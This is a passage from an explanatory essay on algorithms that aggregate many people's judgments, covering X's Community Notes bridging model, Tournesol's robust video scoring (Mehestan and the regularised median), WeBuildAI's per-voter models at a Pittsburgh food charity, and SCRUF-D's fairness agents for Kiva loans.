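| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

Differences in note quality may explain some of this gap, since people probably write more bad notes about elections than about cryptocurrency scams. In a 2026 study of 13 countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the model's factors with independent measures of ideology. Andreou and Sirivianos summarize the study as finding that the factors matched a left–right scale and partly reflected attitudes to elites, and that the system moderated too little of the polarizing content around recent elections.

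Andreou and Sirivianos think part of the problem is that the model has only one axis. They fitted versions with different numbers of axes and tested how well each predicted ratings that weren't used to fit it. The second axis reduced the typical error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions because notes about Ukraine and COVID lie furthest out on it, though they didn't measure anyone's trust directly. To check that the axis didn't just reflect a note's subject, they placed raters on the axes using their ratings of notes on eight other topics. Those positions still helped predict how the raters judged notes on COVID and Ukraine.

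Suppose everyone who trusts health agencies finds a note about vaccines helpful, nobody who distrusts them does, and each group makes up half of the left and half of the right. The note gets 50% approval from both sides. The simplified model gives it a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.20, the same as a mediocre note that half of all raters found helpful for no particular reason. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also united raters on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided raters most on that axis.

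Adding the second axis wouldn't publish these notes automatically, since their intercepts are low in both versions of the model. Somebody would still have to decide which agreements to require. Even fewer notes will appear if they have to bridge both divides, but if bridging either one is enough, a note could appear despite strong opposition from people who distrust institutions. The choice of axes therefore determines which minorities can block a note.

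Outsiders can study these choices because X publishes the ratings and the code. Meta and TikTok run similar programs but had released neither by the end of 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

### Ratings that follow the crowd or avoid the work

Contributors have a reason to predict how others will rate a note, so their ratings may not always be the honest judgments assumed so far. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that a contributor's rating impact goes up when their rating matches the note's final status and down when it doesn't. New contributors can't write notes until their rating impact reaches five.

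Andreou and Sirivianos cite work from 2026 arguing that consensus-based moderation pressures raters with minority views to side with the majority. This pressure could undermine bridging in particular. If a rater on the right calls a note helpful only because they expect it to succeed and want to protect their score, the algorithm counts a shared guess about the outcome as agreement across the divide. Raters who disagree but don't want to risk their score can skip the note, which leaves their disagreement out of the data.

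Effort may affect the ratings too. To judge a note properly, a rater may have to open its sources and check a claim they know nothing about. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' aversion to this effort could make the program less effective. The researchers had two survey participants judge how hard each of 2,250 posts was to fact-check, then compared the answers with what happened to the notes on those posts. About half of the answers were "easy" or "very easy", and about a fifth were "difficult" or "very difficult".

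If raters avoid the difficult fifth of posts, notes on those posts will stay unpublished for lack of ratings, however good they are. Those posts also make claims that an ordinary reader would struggle to check alone. Random invitations can get more people to see the notes, but can't make them follow the links. X could fill the gaps with predicted ratings from simulated raters, although readers might reasonably trust a consensus less if no people had reached it.

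### Giving some raters more say

The model gives equal weight to a careful rater and a careless one, once it has allowed for their leniency and viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose to change this by giving each rater one more number, ρᵤ:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + ρᵤ × *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rater with a high ρ responds strongly to a note's quality, and one with a ρ of zero doesn't respond to it at all. The current model is the special case in which everyone's ρ is 1.

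To estimate ρ, the algorithm subtracts the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from each rating. It then compares the remainder with the quality of each note, as estimated from everyone's ratings:

ρᵤ = (sum of [remainder × note quality] + *c*) ÷ (sum of [note quality²] + *c*)

If the result is negative, ρ becomes zero. The constant *c*, about 2.2 in their data, keeps ρ close to 1 for new raters. If a rater marks every note helpful, their leniency explains all their ratings, so the remainders are zero. If the notes they rate all have quality scores of 0.3 or −0.3, their ρ falls to 0.55 after 20 notes and 0.11 after 200. The algorithm repeats these steps because better values of ρ improve the estimates of note quality, which in turn improve ρ.

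Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most people's weights changed little. The median was 1.01 times the standard weight, the first percentile was 0.48 and the 99th was 1.45, so a rater near the top had about three times the influence of one near the bottom. Sensitivity to quality also seems to be a real trait. When the researchers split each person's ratings in half and measured it in each half, the correlation was 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings.

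They report that the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, which would help with the shortage of raters. But "accuracy" here means closeness to the same model's estimate a few days later, and an estimate can stabilize quickly and still be wrong. The weights also seem too similar to explain the whole reduction. The formula that Goyal and colleagues derive for an idealized case gives a reduction of only 3% or 4% for weights with this spread.

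The tests on simulated ratings are more informative because the researchers knew each note's true quality. The error fell only from 0.107 to 0.101 when all the raters were good, but from 0.194 to 0.143 when 30% of them ignored quality. So the method appears to help mainly when there are many bad raters to discount.

Organised attacks are harder to stop. In another test, groups of established raters with normal records all marked good notes from the other side as unhelpful. The new weights reduced the damage to those notes' scores by 8% to 39%. Tournesol puts a fixed limit on each voter's influence, which doesn't depend on detecting bad behaviour first.

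The proposal could increase the pressure to conform, because ρ gives more influence to raters whose ratings match the quality inferred from everyone's ratings. A specialist who correctly rejects a popular but wrong note loses influence. The 2026 work on conformity proposes weighting people by how reliable they have proved, whether or not they agree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues tested a simple version of that idea, giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well. It favoured ideological extremists, because someone who always votes with their side is very predictable. Goyal and colleagues' own weights were almost unrelated to how extreme a rater was. Neither approach can identify such a specialist without outside evidence about which notes are correct.

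### Falsehoods that divide people

Critics object that bridging fails where people most need corrections. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. When a helpful note appeared, the median delay was more than 15 hours, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* makes a similar argument about divisive topics, where raters often can't agree that a post is misleading.

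Leaving a post unlabelled can also affect how readers judge it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and others in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. A program that labels scams reliably but election rumours rarely might therefore make the rumours more credible.

The first argument for caution is that X could lose some of its readers' trust in notes by publishing ones that only one side accepts. Readers might then start to ignore notes about scams as well. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people on both sides of US politics trusted community notes more than labels written by the platform. In surveys by Wojcik and colleagues, people with diverse political affiliations found notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by the old supermajority rule. On Twitter, people who saw the notes were less likely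 to share the posts.

Lowering the threshold would also be a poor way to publish more accurate notes. At 0.20, Note A would qualify on its intercept with 45 approvals from the left and none from the right. It might be a sound correction that the right refuses to accept, or a partisan attack that the left enjoys. The votes would be the same in either case, so no threshold can separate the two. A cautious threshold therefore seems right for a system that has only votes, even though some accurate notes will go unpublished.

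Bridging would have different drawbacks in a feed, where researchers have also proposed using it. Community Notes can show no note when raters disagree, but a feed always has to show something. If the feed's objective were the intercept alone, posts about scams would tend to replace posts about elections, and users who wanted political news would see less of it, even when it was accurate.

For divisive claims, X could add evidence that doesn't depend on votes. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend fact-checking without bridging where there are too few raters to form a consensus, and a platform could do the same where many raters are deadlocked. Professional fact-checkers can judge a claim without waiting for the two sides to agree. But they would have trouble persuading both sides, because in a survey that Wojcik and colleagues cite, about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour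 one side.

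## Tournesol: scoring videos from a few comparisons

Tournesol is a non-profit platform that uses volunteers' comparisons of YouTube videos to recommend videos to other people. Community Notes can leave a note unpublished when it has too few ratings, but Tournesol has to rank thousands of videos that only a handful of people have compared.

Lê-Nguyên Hoang, a researcher who also made science videos for YouTube, was worried about the site's recommendations and about troll campaigns. Hoang and some friends built Tournesol in their spare time and founded the association behind it in April 2021, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*.

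### What contributors do

A contributor picks two videos and drags a slider towards the one that should be recommended more widely. Leaving the slider in the middle means the two deserve similar scores. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) also lists nine optional criteria, such as whether a video is reliable, easy to follow or likely to encourage better habits. Contributors can skip any criterion, state how confident they are, and keep their judgments private.

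The main criterion is about what other people should see. A contributor may enjoy a video without thinking that millions of people should watch it. TikTok seeks a similar judgment when it surveys people about whether a video is suitable for the platform.

Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons over star ratings because people use rating scales differently. A mathematics video reviewed by very rigorous people may get a lower reliability score than a video on another subject reviewed by less demanding people. A comparison avoids part of this problem, since a strict reviewer is presumably strict about both videos.

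Few people take part in Tournesol. In September 2024, *Tournesol (English)*, a feed of the platform's recommendations, listed a video that ranked 334th of 11,537, in the top 3%, with 18 comparisons by four contributors. Another ranked 276th of 11,502 with 51 comparisons by 12 contributors. In one week, the community evaluated 19 new videos in English.

The best recent user figures are for Tournesol's browser extension, which shows Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page. The Firefox version had 1,707 users in May 2026, down from 1,916 in autumn 2025. The Chrome version had about 3,000 in June 2026, according to ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension*. The extension works without an account, so many of these users may never have compared any videos, and there are probably fewer active contributors.

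### From comparisons to a score

Tournesol's scoring software, Solidago, works in six steps:

1. Trust: accounts with an email address from a trusted institution start out trusted, and people can vouch for one another to extend that trust.
2. Voting rights: Solidago converts trust into a weight for each contributor on each video. An account with little trust can still get some weight, up to a limit that rises with the total trust of the other people who scored the video.
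3. Individual models: it estimates scores for the videos that each contributor has compared, using that person's own comparisons.
4. Common scaling: it stretches and shifts each person's scores to make them comparable with everyone else's.
5. Aggregation: it combines the scaled scores for each video, using a kind of median that limits each person's influence.
6. Display: it converts the result to a number between −100 and 100.

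To estimate one person's scores, Solidago uses a generalized Bradley–Terry model, which treats each slider position as noisy evidence about the gap between two scores. If *r* runs from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right end, then

chance of position *r* is proportional to exp(*r* × (score of right-hand video − score of left-hand video))

When two videos have equal scores, every slider position is equally likely. A gap of 1 between the scores puts the slider at about 66 out of 100 on average, a gap of 3 at about 84, and a gap of 5 at about 90.

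The model also penalizes scores far from zero, because a contributor who has made only one comparison has given very little information. If the penalty is half the square of each score, and the contributor drags the slider all the way to the right, the two videos get scores of about 0.62 and −0.62. Without the penalty, the estimated gap would be infinite.

### Limiting one voter's influence

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) provide the theory behind the scaling and aggregation steps in *Robust Sparse Voting*. They point out that on a platform with far more items than honest voters can review, some items will have no honest scores, so a single malicious voter could decide the result for those items. The threat is real, since Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

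The security condition is called Lipschitz resilience. A voting method is *L*-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's scores changes the result for each item by at most *L*. A group of *F* malicious voters can then move any item's result by at most *F* × *L*, and the method doesn't have to detect who they are.

The mean fails this test. If nine people give a video 0, a tenth person can raise the mean to 50 by giving it 500. A bounded scale would limit this effect, but a video's only voter could still set its score to any value on the scale.

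The median ignores extreme values when there are many voters, but it gives a lone voter full control. It can also be unstable with many voters. Suppose 1,000 people give a video 0 and 1,000 give it 10. Any number from 0 to 10 is a median, and Allouah and colleagues pick the one closest to zero. If one more person votes 10, the median jumps from 0 to 10.

They replace it with the quadratically regularised median:

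result = the value of *z* that minimizes *z*²/(2*L*) + sum of |*z* − score|

The sum runs over the scores people gave and, on its own, would produce the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, which matters most when there are few votes.

Suppose *L* is 1 and one voter gives a video a score of 5. For *z* below 5, the total is *z*²/2 + 5 − *z*, which is smallest at *z* = 1, so the result is 1. If ten voters all give it 5, the total is *z*²/2 + 10 × (5 − *z*), which falls until *z* reaches 5 and then rises, so the result is 5.

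| Voters who give the video 5 | Ordinary median | Regularised median (*L* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |

Each voter in effect pulls the result towards their own score with the same force, however far away that score is. A lone voter who reports 500 instead of 5 still gets a result of 1, which removes much of the incentive to exaggerate. Hoang and colleagues describe an earlier version of this principle as "one contributor, one unit force". Changing a vote can move the result twice as far as withdrawing it. A lone voter who switches from 5 to −5 moves the result from 1 to −1, while withdrawing the vote moves it only to 0.

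In the split-crowd example, the extra vote for 10 moves the regularised median from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10.

The pull towards zero can also be read as an assumption about people who haven't voted. The regularised median is the ordinary median of the real votes combined with imaginary votes, which are spread evenly on both sides of zero with one for every 2*L* points of the scale. With *L* = 1 there is one imaginary vote for every two points, and with *L* = 0.1 there are five for every point. The number of imaginary votes doesn't depend on how many real people stayed silent, so the method treats a video that a million people watched without scoring the same as one that nobody has seen.

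A limit per voter is of little use if one person can create a thousand accounts, so Tournesol also needs the trust step. The limit also helps protect privacy. If a platform adds random noise in proportion to *L*, anyone who sees the published scores can learn very little about whether a particular person voted.

### Two scales and four videos

A method that ignored all votes would be perfectly resilient, so Allouah and colleagues add a second condition, sparse unanimity. It covers voters who all have the same underlying preferences but express them on different scales and score different items. The method must recover the shared preferences, apart from the choice of scale, whenever two things are true:

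- Any two voters have at least two items in common, and each of them gives those two items different scores.
- Every item has more than some minimum number of scores. The minimum can depend on the true preferences but not on who scored what.

They illustrate the condition with four videos:

| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preferences | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter A | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
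| Voter B | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A subtracts 1 from every true score, while B doubles the true scores and adds 2. They agree completely, but A's scores look harsh and B's look enthusiastic. Once enough people vote like A and B, a method that satisfies sparse unanimity has to recover the true gaps between neighbouring videos, which are in the ratio 1:2:1.

Averaging the raw scores gives −3, −1, 2 and 6, with gaps in the ratio 2:3:4. Video 4 looks much too good because only B, who uses high numbers, has scored it.

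The obvious correction, rescaling each voter's scores separately so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1, overstates the gap between Videos 2 and 3. A's scores become 0, ⅓ and 1, and B's become 0, ⅔ and 1. The averages are 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, with gaps in the ratio 1:4:1. Video 3 gets A's top score only because A hadn't seen Video 4, and Video 2 gets B's bottom score only because B hadn't seen Video 1.

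The error can be much worse with more videos. Suppose everyone agrees that Video 1 is worth 1 point, Video 2 is worth 2, and so on up to Video 100. Each voter scores Video 1, Video 2 and one other. After rescaling, that other video always gets a 1, so Videos 3 to 100 all tie. If equal numbers of people score each of those tied videos, the correlation between the results and the true scores is only about 0.24.

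Allouah and colleagues prove that this correlation falls to zero as the number of videos grows. Their result covers every reasonable way of rescaling each voter's scores separately and then every reasonable way of combining them one video at a time, including the mean and both kinds of median. This impossibility holds even when all the voters are honest and want the same thing, whereas Arrow's theorem depends on disagreement between voters.

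### Finding a common scale

Mehestan, the method that Allouah and colleagues propose, uses the videos that voters have in common to compare their scales. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of voters, compare the gaps between their scores for the same videos. Each voter's gaps suggest a factor by which to stretch the other's scale, and each voter's final factor is an average of these suggestions.
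3. Use the videos they share to work out how far to shift each voter's scores up or down, again by averaging suggestions.
4. Take the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each video.

In the four-video example, A and B both have a gap of ⅔ between Videos 2 and 3 after the first step, so neither scale needs stretching. But A's scores for those two videos are ⅓ higher than B's. Mehestan averages the suggested shifts, including a zero from each voter's comparison with themselves, so it lowers A's scores by ⅙ and raises B's by ⅙.

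| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A, adjusted | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Voter B, adjusted | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

A and B now agree exactly on the videos they share, and the gaps are in the correct ratio of 1:2:1.

Because voters influence one another's scales, a hostile voter could try to shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent seemed almost indifferent between all the videos. Mehestan therefore takes a regularised median of the suggestions and pulls any that are too far from it back to the edge of an allowed range before averaging them. The range widens as more voters take part, so a large enough group of honest voters gets a plain average.

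Mehestan is both *L*-Lipschitz resilient and sparsely unanimous. The number of scores per video that guarantees recovery is

(8/*L*) × (largest gap between true scores ÷ smallest nonzero gap)²

For the four videos, this is 8 × 4² = 128 when *L* is 1, and 1,280 when *L* is 0.1. The formula is conservative, because with *L* = 1 nine voters like A and nine like B would be enough. It also grows quickly, requiring 78,408 scores per video for 100 videos with evenly spaced scores. The two highly ranked Tournesol videos above had four and 12 contributors.

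The requirement that any two voters share at least two videos is also hard to meet. If two people each scored 20 of about 11,500 videos at random, they would share 0.03 videos on average. Real contributors probably overlap more, because many watch the same channels. But if someone reviews only videos that nobody else has seen, Mehestan can't compare their scale with anyone else's.

### Tests on simulated voters

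Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. All the honest voters had the same true preferences but used randomly chosen scales. To make the missing scores less random, they deleted the scores for the best fifth of the items for half of the voters, and the scores for the worst fifth for the other half. They compared Mehestan with an ordinary median of the raw scores and with a median taken after rescaling each voter's scores separately.

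The ordinary median failed to recover the true preferences. Mehestan recovered them once voters had scored enough items, while separate rescaling fell short even with many more scores. But when scores were very sparse, separate rescaling did better than Mehestan, because too few voters had scored the same items. A small platform could therefore do worse by adopting Mehestan before it has enough scores.

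They then added malicious voters, who all submitted the same random scores for every item. Honest voters scored only about 8% of the items, or 24 each. If 15 of the 150 voters were malicious, a typical item would have 15 false scores and about 11 honest ones. Under these attacks, Mehestan performed poorly with no limit on influence and better with *L* = 0.1. The limit reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers.

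These attackers were fairly crude, since they didn't choose their scores to exploit the method. Allouah and colleagues leave open how much a voter could gain by misreporting strategically.

### What a score of zero means

A video with no votes gets a score of 0, so its rank depends on the other videos' scores. Mehestan initially sets each voter's lowest score to 0, so a video with a score of 0 tends to rank near the bottom. In the four-video example, a fifth video with no votes would rank above Video 1 and below the other three.

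Now suppose the fifth video is as good as Video 4, and one person who votes like B has scored it. Mehestan uses *L*/7 instead of *L* in each averaging step so that the combined effect of the steps stays within *L*. With *L* = 1, one vote can raise the video only to 0.14, below Video 2 at 0.17. It would take nine voters to raise it to 1.17, Video 4's score.

A designer can move zero by subtracting the same number from everyone's adjusted scores before taking the regularised median.

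| Amount subtracted | Scores of the four videos, with enough voters | Rank of an unscored video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17, 0.17, 0.83, 1.17 | Fourth of five |
| 0.5 | −0.67, −0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | Third of five |
| 1.5 | −1.67, −1.33, −0.67, −0.33 | First of five |

Each of these settings favors some videos over others. If zero is high, unknown videos outrank ones that many people have reviewed, and spammers can reach the top by uploading new material. If zero is low, a good video from an unknown creator may stay near the bottom because nobody finds it and makes the comparisons it needs to rise.

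A low zero seems better for Tournesol, whose recommendations also reach people who took no part in the scoring. It would work best if the platform also asked contributors to review some videos that have few or no comparisons. Showing the number of contributors also helps readers distinguish a score that is low for lack of votes from a low score that many people agreed on.

### When voters disagree

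Sparse unanimity applies only when everybody agrees, but contributors to a real platform disagree. A stronger condition would require the method to recover any preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can meet it.

The split crowd shows why the two aims conflict. After the extra vote, 1,001 people wanted a score of 10 and 1,000 wanted 0, but the regularised median was 1. If a method always adopted the majority's score, that score would jump when one or two people changed sides, which Lipschitz resilience rules out.

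A clearer majority can determine a single video's score. If 60 people give it 5 and 40 give it 0, the regularised median with *L* = 1 is 5. Finding a common scale is harder, because people in the minority also influence how much everyone else's scores are stretched and shifted. Members of the majority who reviewed different videos may then end up on slightly different scales, even though they agree with one another.

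If the conjecture is true, a platform has to decide how much of the majority's control to give up for protection against manipulation. A low *L* makes sense where fake accounts are common and a bad recommendation could do serious harm. But it also means a real majority needs more people to change a score, which is a big drawback on a platform where 12 contributors is a good turnout.

### Adding ratings to comparisons

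One way to get more feedback is to ask for an easier kind. Comparing two long videos means keeping both in mind, while rating one may take a single click. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) presents SCoRa, a model that learns from both comparisons and ratings. Hoang and Oscar Villemaud, both members of the Tournesol association, are among the researchers.

SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. This item's score, which the model estimates from the data, is the neutral level above which people tend to rate things favourably. Comparisons alone can't provide this level, because someone who prefers one video to another may think both are excellent or both are terrible.

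Fageot and colleagues tested the model on 100 simulated items. A user had a fixed amount of effort to divide between ratings and comparisons. When a rating and a comparison took the same effort and every item mattered equally, mixing them brought no benefit, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

They then changed the test to look more like a recommender system. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the user's feedback budget as a rating, and mistakes about the best items counted much more than mistakes about the rest. The simulated user rated items first, and the system then mostly chose highly rated items for the comparisons. A mixture of ratings and comparisons now did best. In one test with the largest budget, accuracy rose from about 0.6 with either kind of feedback alone to more than 0.9 with both, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It hardly mattered how the user divided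 the budget, provided that each kind got at least a tenth.

The ratings identified, with little effort, which items were probably good, and the comparisons then ranked those items. This could suit Tournesol, which mainly needs to know which videos are best. Ratings would also let people contribute after watching only one video.

But the largest gain came from a test with plentiful feedback. One user had a budget equal in effort to 100,000 ratings for 100 items, or 1,000 per item. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several independent ratings of the same item from one person seems unrealistic. The gains were smaller with lower budgets, so they may be modest for someone who has time for only a few answers.

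SCoRa's resilience guarantee limits the effect of each rating or comparison, but not the total effect of each person. Someone who submits a thousand ratings can therefore have far more influence than someone who submits one, so a platform would still need to limit each person's influence when it combines everyone's scores.

### How well volunteers represent viewers

The limit on influence protects viewers from a few dishonest contributors, but it doesn't make the honest ones representative. Tournesol's trusted email domains have included those of the Swiss university EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. They exclude Gmail, where anyone can open many accounts. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that email checks alone exclude most potential contributors, and vouching is meant to let more in. But people mostly vouch for people they know, so the new contributors may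 resemble the existing ones.

The criteria also reflect the founders' priorities. A different team might have asked whether a video is funny, locally relevant or respectful of tradition. Contributors can consider all of these under the main criterion, but only they decide how much each one matters.

Unlike bridging, the regularised median gives no extra weight to agreement between opposed groups. If 12 contributors who share a profession and a political outlook like a video, their votes count as much as those of 12 people with nothing in common. On a divisive subject, the score may therefore mostly reflect which side has more contributors.

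Tournesol asks contributors for demographic information, so it could give more weight to underrepresented groups. However, four people can't represent a video's viewers well under any weighting. Larger weights also weaken the protection against manipulation. A contributor who counts as ten people can move a score by 10*L*. To reduce this to *L*, the platform would have to cut everyone's influence to a tenth, and an ordinary group would then need ten times as many members to have the same effect.

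The extension's page appeals for "a very large panel of citizens". More volunteers would make the scores less dependent on any one person, but the panel would represent YouTube's viewers better only if the new volunteers differed from the current ones.

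## Food donations and microloans: votes cast for people who are not present

On Tournesol, a video that nobody has compared gets no votes. Two research systems avoid this problem by casting votes on behalf of people who are absent when a decision is made. WeBuildAI, built for a food charity in Pittsburgh, learns a model of each participant's preferences and counts the models' votes on every donation. SCRUF-D, which its developers tested on data from the microlending site Kiva, uses software agents to vote on behalf of groups of borrowers when a lender opens the site.

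### A model of each voter

The charity 412 Food Rescue passes on surplus food from shops and caterers. When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher picks a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

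In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with the charity to design an algorithm that recommends recipients. The main difficulty was a trade-off between distance and need. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so this also favours recipients in those areas.

The voters were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. For example, one recipient might be ten minutes away in a neighbourhood with 10% poverty, and the other 35 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 40% poverty. The descriptions also covered income, access to fresh food, the number of people served and recent donations. Lee and colleagues had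 chosen these factors from earlier interviews.

They then fitted a formula to each person's answers:

score of a recipient = *b*₁ × travel time + *b*₂ × poverty rate + … + *b*ₖ × weeks since last donation

Each person has their own weights *b*. The fitting procedure searches for weights that give a higher score to the recipient that person chose, allowing for some randomness in the answers. The scores represent what the person thinks does the most good, rather than what they would gain themselves.

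Fifteen people also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then compared it with their learned model on 50 new questions. For the 14 with published figures, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers, and the handwritten rules 78%. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One manager preferred his rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, to a model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than from case-by-case answers.

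The two methods could produce different votes from the same person. One staff member's answers emphasised travel time because the questions reminded her of daily operations, while her handwritten rule favoured poorer areas. Baum's example of the fast-driving environmentalist has the same problem, but the staff member saw both versions and chose the learned model.

The volunteers' models varied widely, which showed staff that they had been wrong to assume volunteers cared mostly about travel time. One staff member said, "I think you end up hearing from the people who care."

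### How many votes each group received

For each donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights participants suggested, then divided each group's votes evenly among its members.

| Group | Votes out of 100 | Models | Votes per model |
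|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

Participants gave staff the most votes because staff know the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the fewest votes or as few as any other group, because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

A hypothetical choice between three pantries shows how much influence 46 votes can have:

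| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near, Middle, Far |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Far, Middle, Near |
| Volunteers | 19 | Far, Near, Middle |
| Donors | 11 | Far, Middle, Near |

Near wins with 111 points to Far's 108, although groups with 54 of the 100 votes rank Far first. If each group had 25 votes, Far would win easily.

A dispatcher then sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice, so the staff have that power as well as nearly half the votes. Most participants wanted a person to make the choice, because a dispatcher may know things the formula leaves out. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty, income and access to food.

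### What the votes would have changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. They compared its choices with those the dispatchers made and with random ones. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
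| Gini index | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that got the fewest | About 5% | About 20% | – |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 | – |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% | – |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | – |

Random choice spread donations more evenly than the vote did, so a charity that cared only about equal numbers of donations wouldn't need a vote. The algorithm's advantage was sending more food to poorer areas while still shortening the typical trip.

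These results come from a simulation, which excluded organisations that couldn't take the type of food or weren't open long enough. Real dispatchers also have to find a recipient who will accept the food and a volunteer who will drive it, so some of the improvement might disappear. Lee and colleagues didn't test one person's simple formula based on distance and poverty. Such a formula might have done as well, so we can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from voting.

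The participants said that taking part made them trust the algorithm more. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that community participation can align an algorithm with local values, but warns that repeated consultations without visible results may tire people out. Taking part in WeBuildAI was demanding, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out before the end because their schedules or jobs changed.

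### When the predicted votes are wrong

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied what happens when such models make mistakes. They use "virtual democracy" to mean learning each voter's preferences from examples and letting predicted votes decide new cases. The food project's models predicted about 90% of pairs correctly, so the researchers looked for a voting rule that would usually give the same result as the voters' true rankings.

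They assumed that a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more it differs from the true one:

chance of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^*d*

Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ is between 0 and 1. Two options next to each other in a voter's true ranking stay in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and options far apart rarely swap.

Suppose 100 people rank ten pantries and φ is 0.25. Of these people, 55 rank pantry X first and pantry Y second, while the other 45 rank Y first and X last. A model will put X and Y in the wrong order for about 20% of the 55, but for almost none of the 45.

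| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True votes, head to head | 55 | 45 |
| Predicted votes, head to head | 44 | 56 |
| True Borda points | 495 | 845 |
| Predicted Borda points | 492 | 823 |

The prediction errors reverse the majority but hardly affect the Borda totals, because swapping two adjacent options in a ranking changes each one's score by only one point. Adding more voters would make this reversal almost certain.

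Kahng and colleagues proved that Borda is robust in this sense. If the average scores of two options are far enough apart, the chance that Borda ranks them in the wrong order falls exponentially with the number of voters. They also proved that no rule is robust in this sense if it follows pairwise majorities whenever those form a consistent ranking. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less.

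But a robust rule isn't necessarily a better one. Borda ranks Y above X even with perfect predictions, although a majority prefers X. Someone who thinks the majority should win will still object to this result, even though prediction errors don't change it.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If they all undervalued poverty, perhaps because the questions left out something that matters in poor areas, counting more votes wouldn't help. Unequal voting weights also make averaging less effective. WeBuildAI's 23 models average out independent errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted ones would, because three staff models hold so much of the voting weight.

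Borda's advantage also depends on the designer's aim. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes, like Yang, that people choose more reliably when they care more. It proves the same upper limit on distortion, the worst-case loss of welfare, for Borda and for Copeland, a rule based on pairwise majorities. A designer who wants to maximize welfare, rather than reproduce the result of the true votes, therefore has less reason to prefer Borda.

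### Agents for groups of borrowers

Kiva is a non-profit site where people fund small loans, mostly in the developing world. Its recommender can learn lenders' tastes from the loans they have funded. Borrowers don't receive the recommendations, so a system that learns only from lenders takes no account of what borrowers want.

Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, describe SCRUF-D, which adds a software agent for each concern about fairness. These are not agents in the sense now common for language models, as *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations* (2026) points out. Each consists of three functions:

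- The fairness function gives recent recommendations a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they met the agent's target.
- The compatibility function estimates, also from 0 to 1, whether the current lender is a good person to show the agent's loans to.
- The preference function gives each loan a score.

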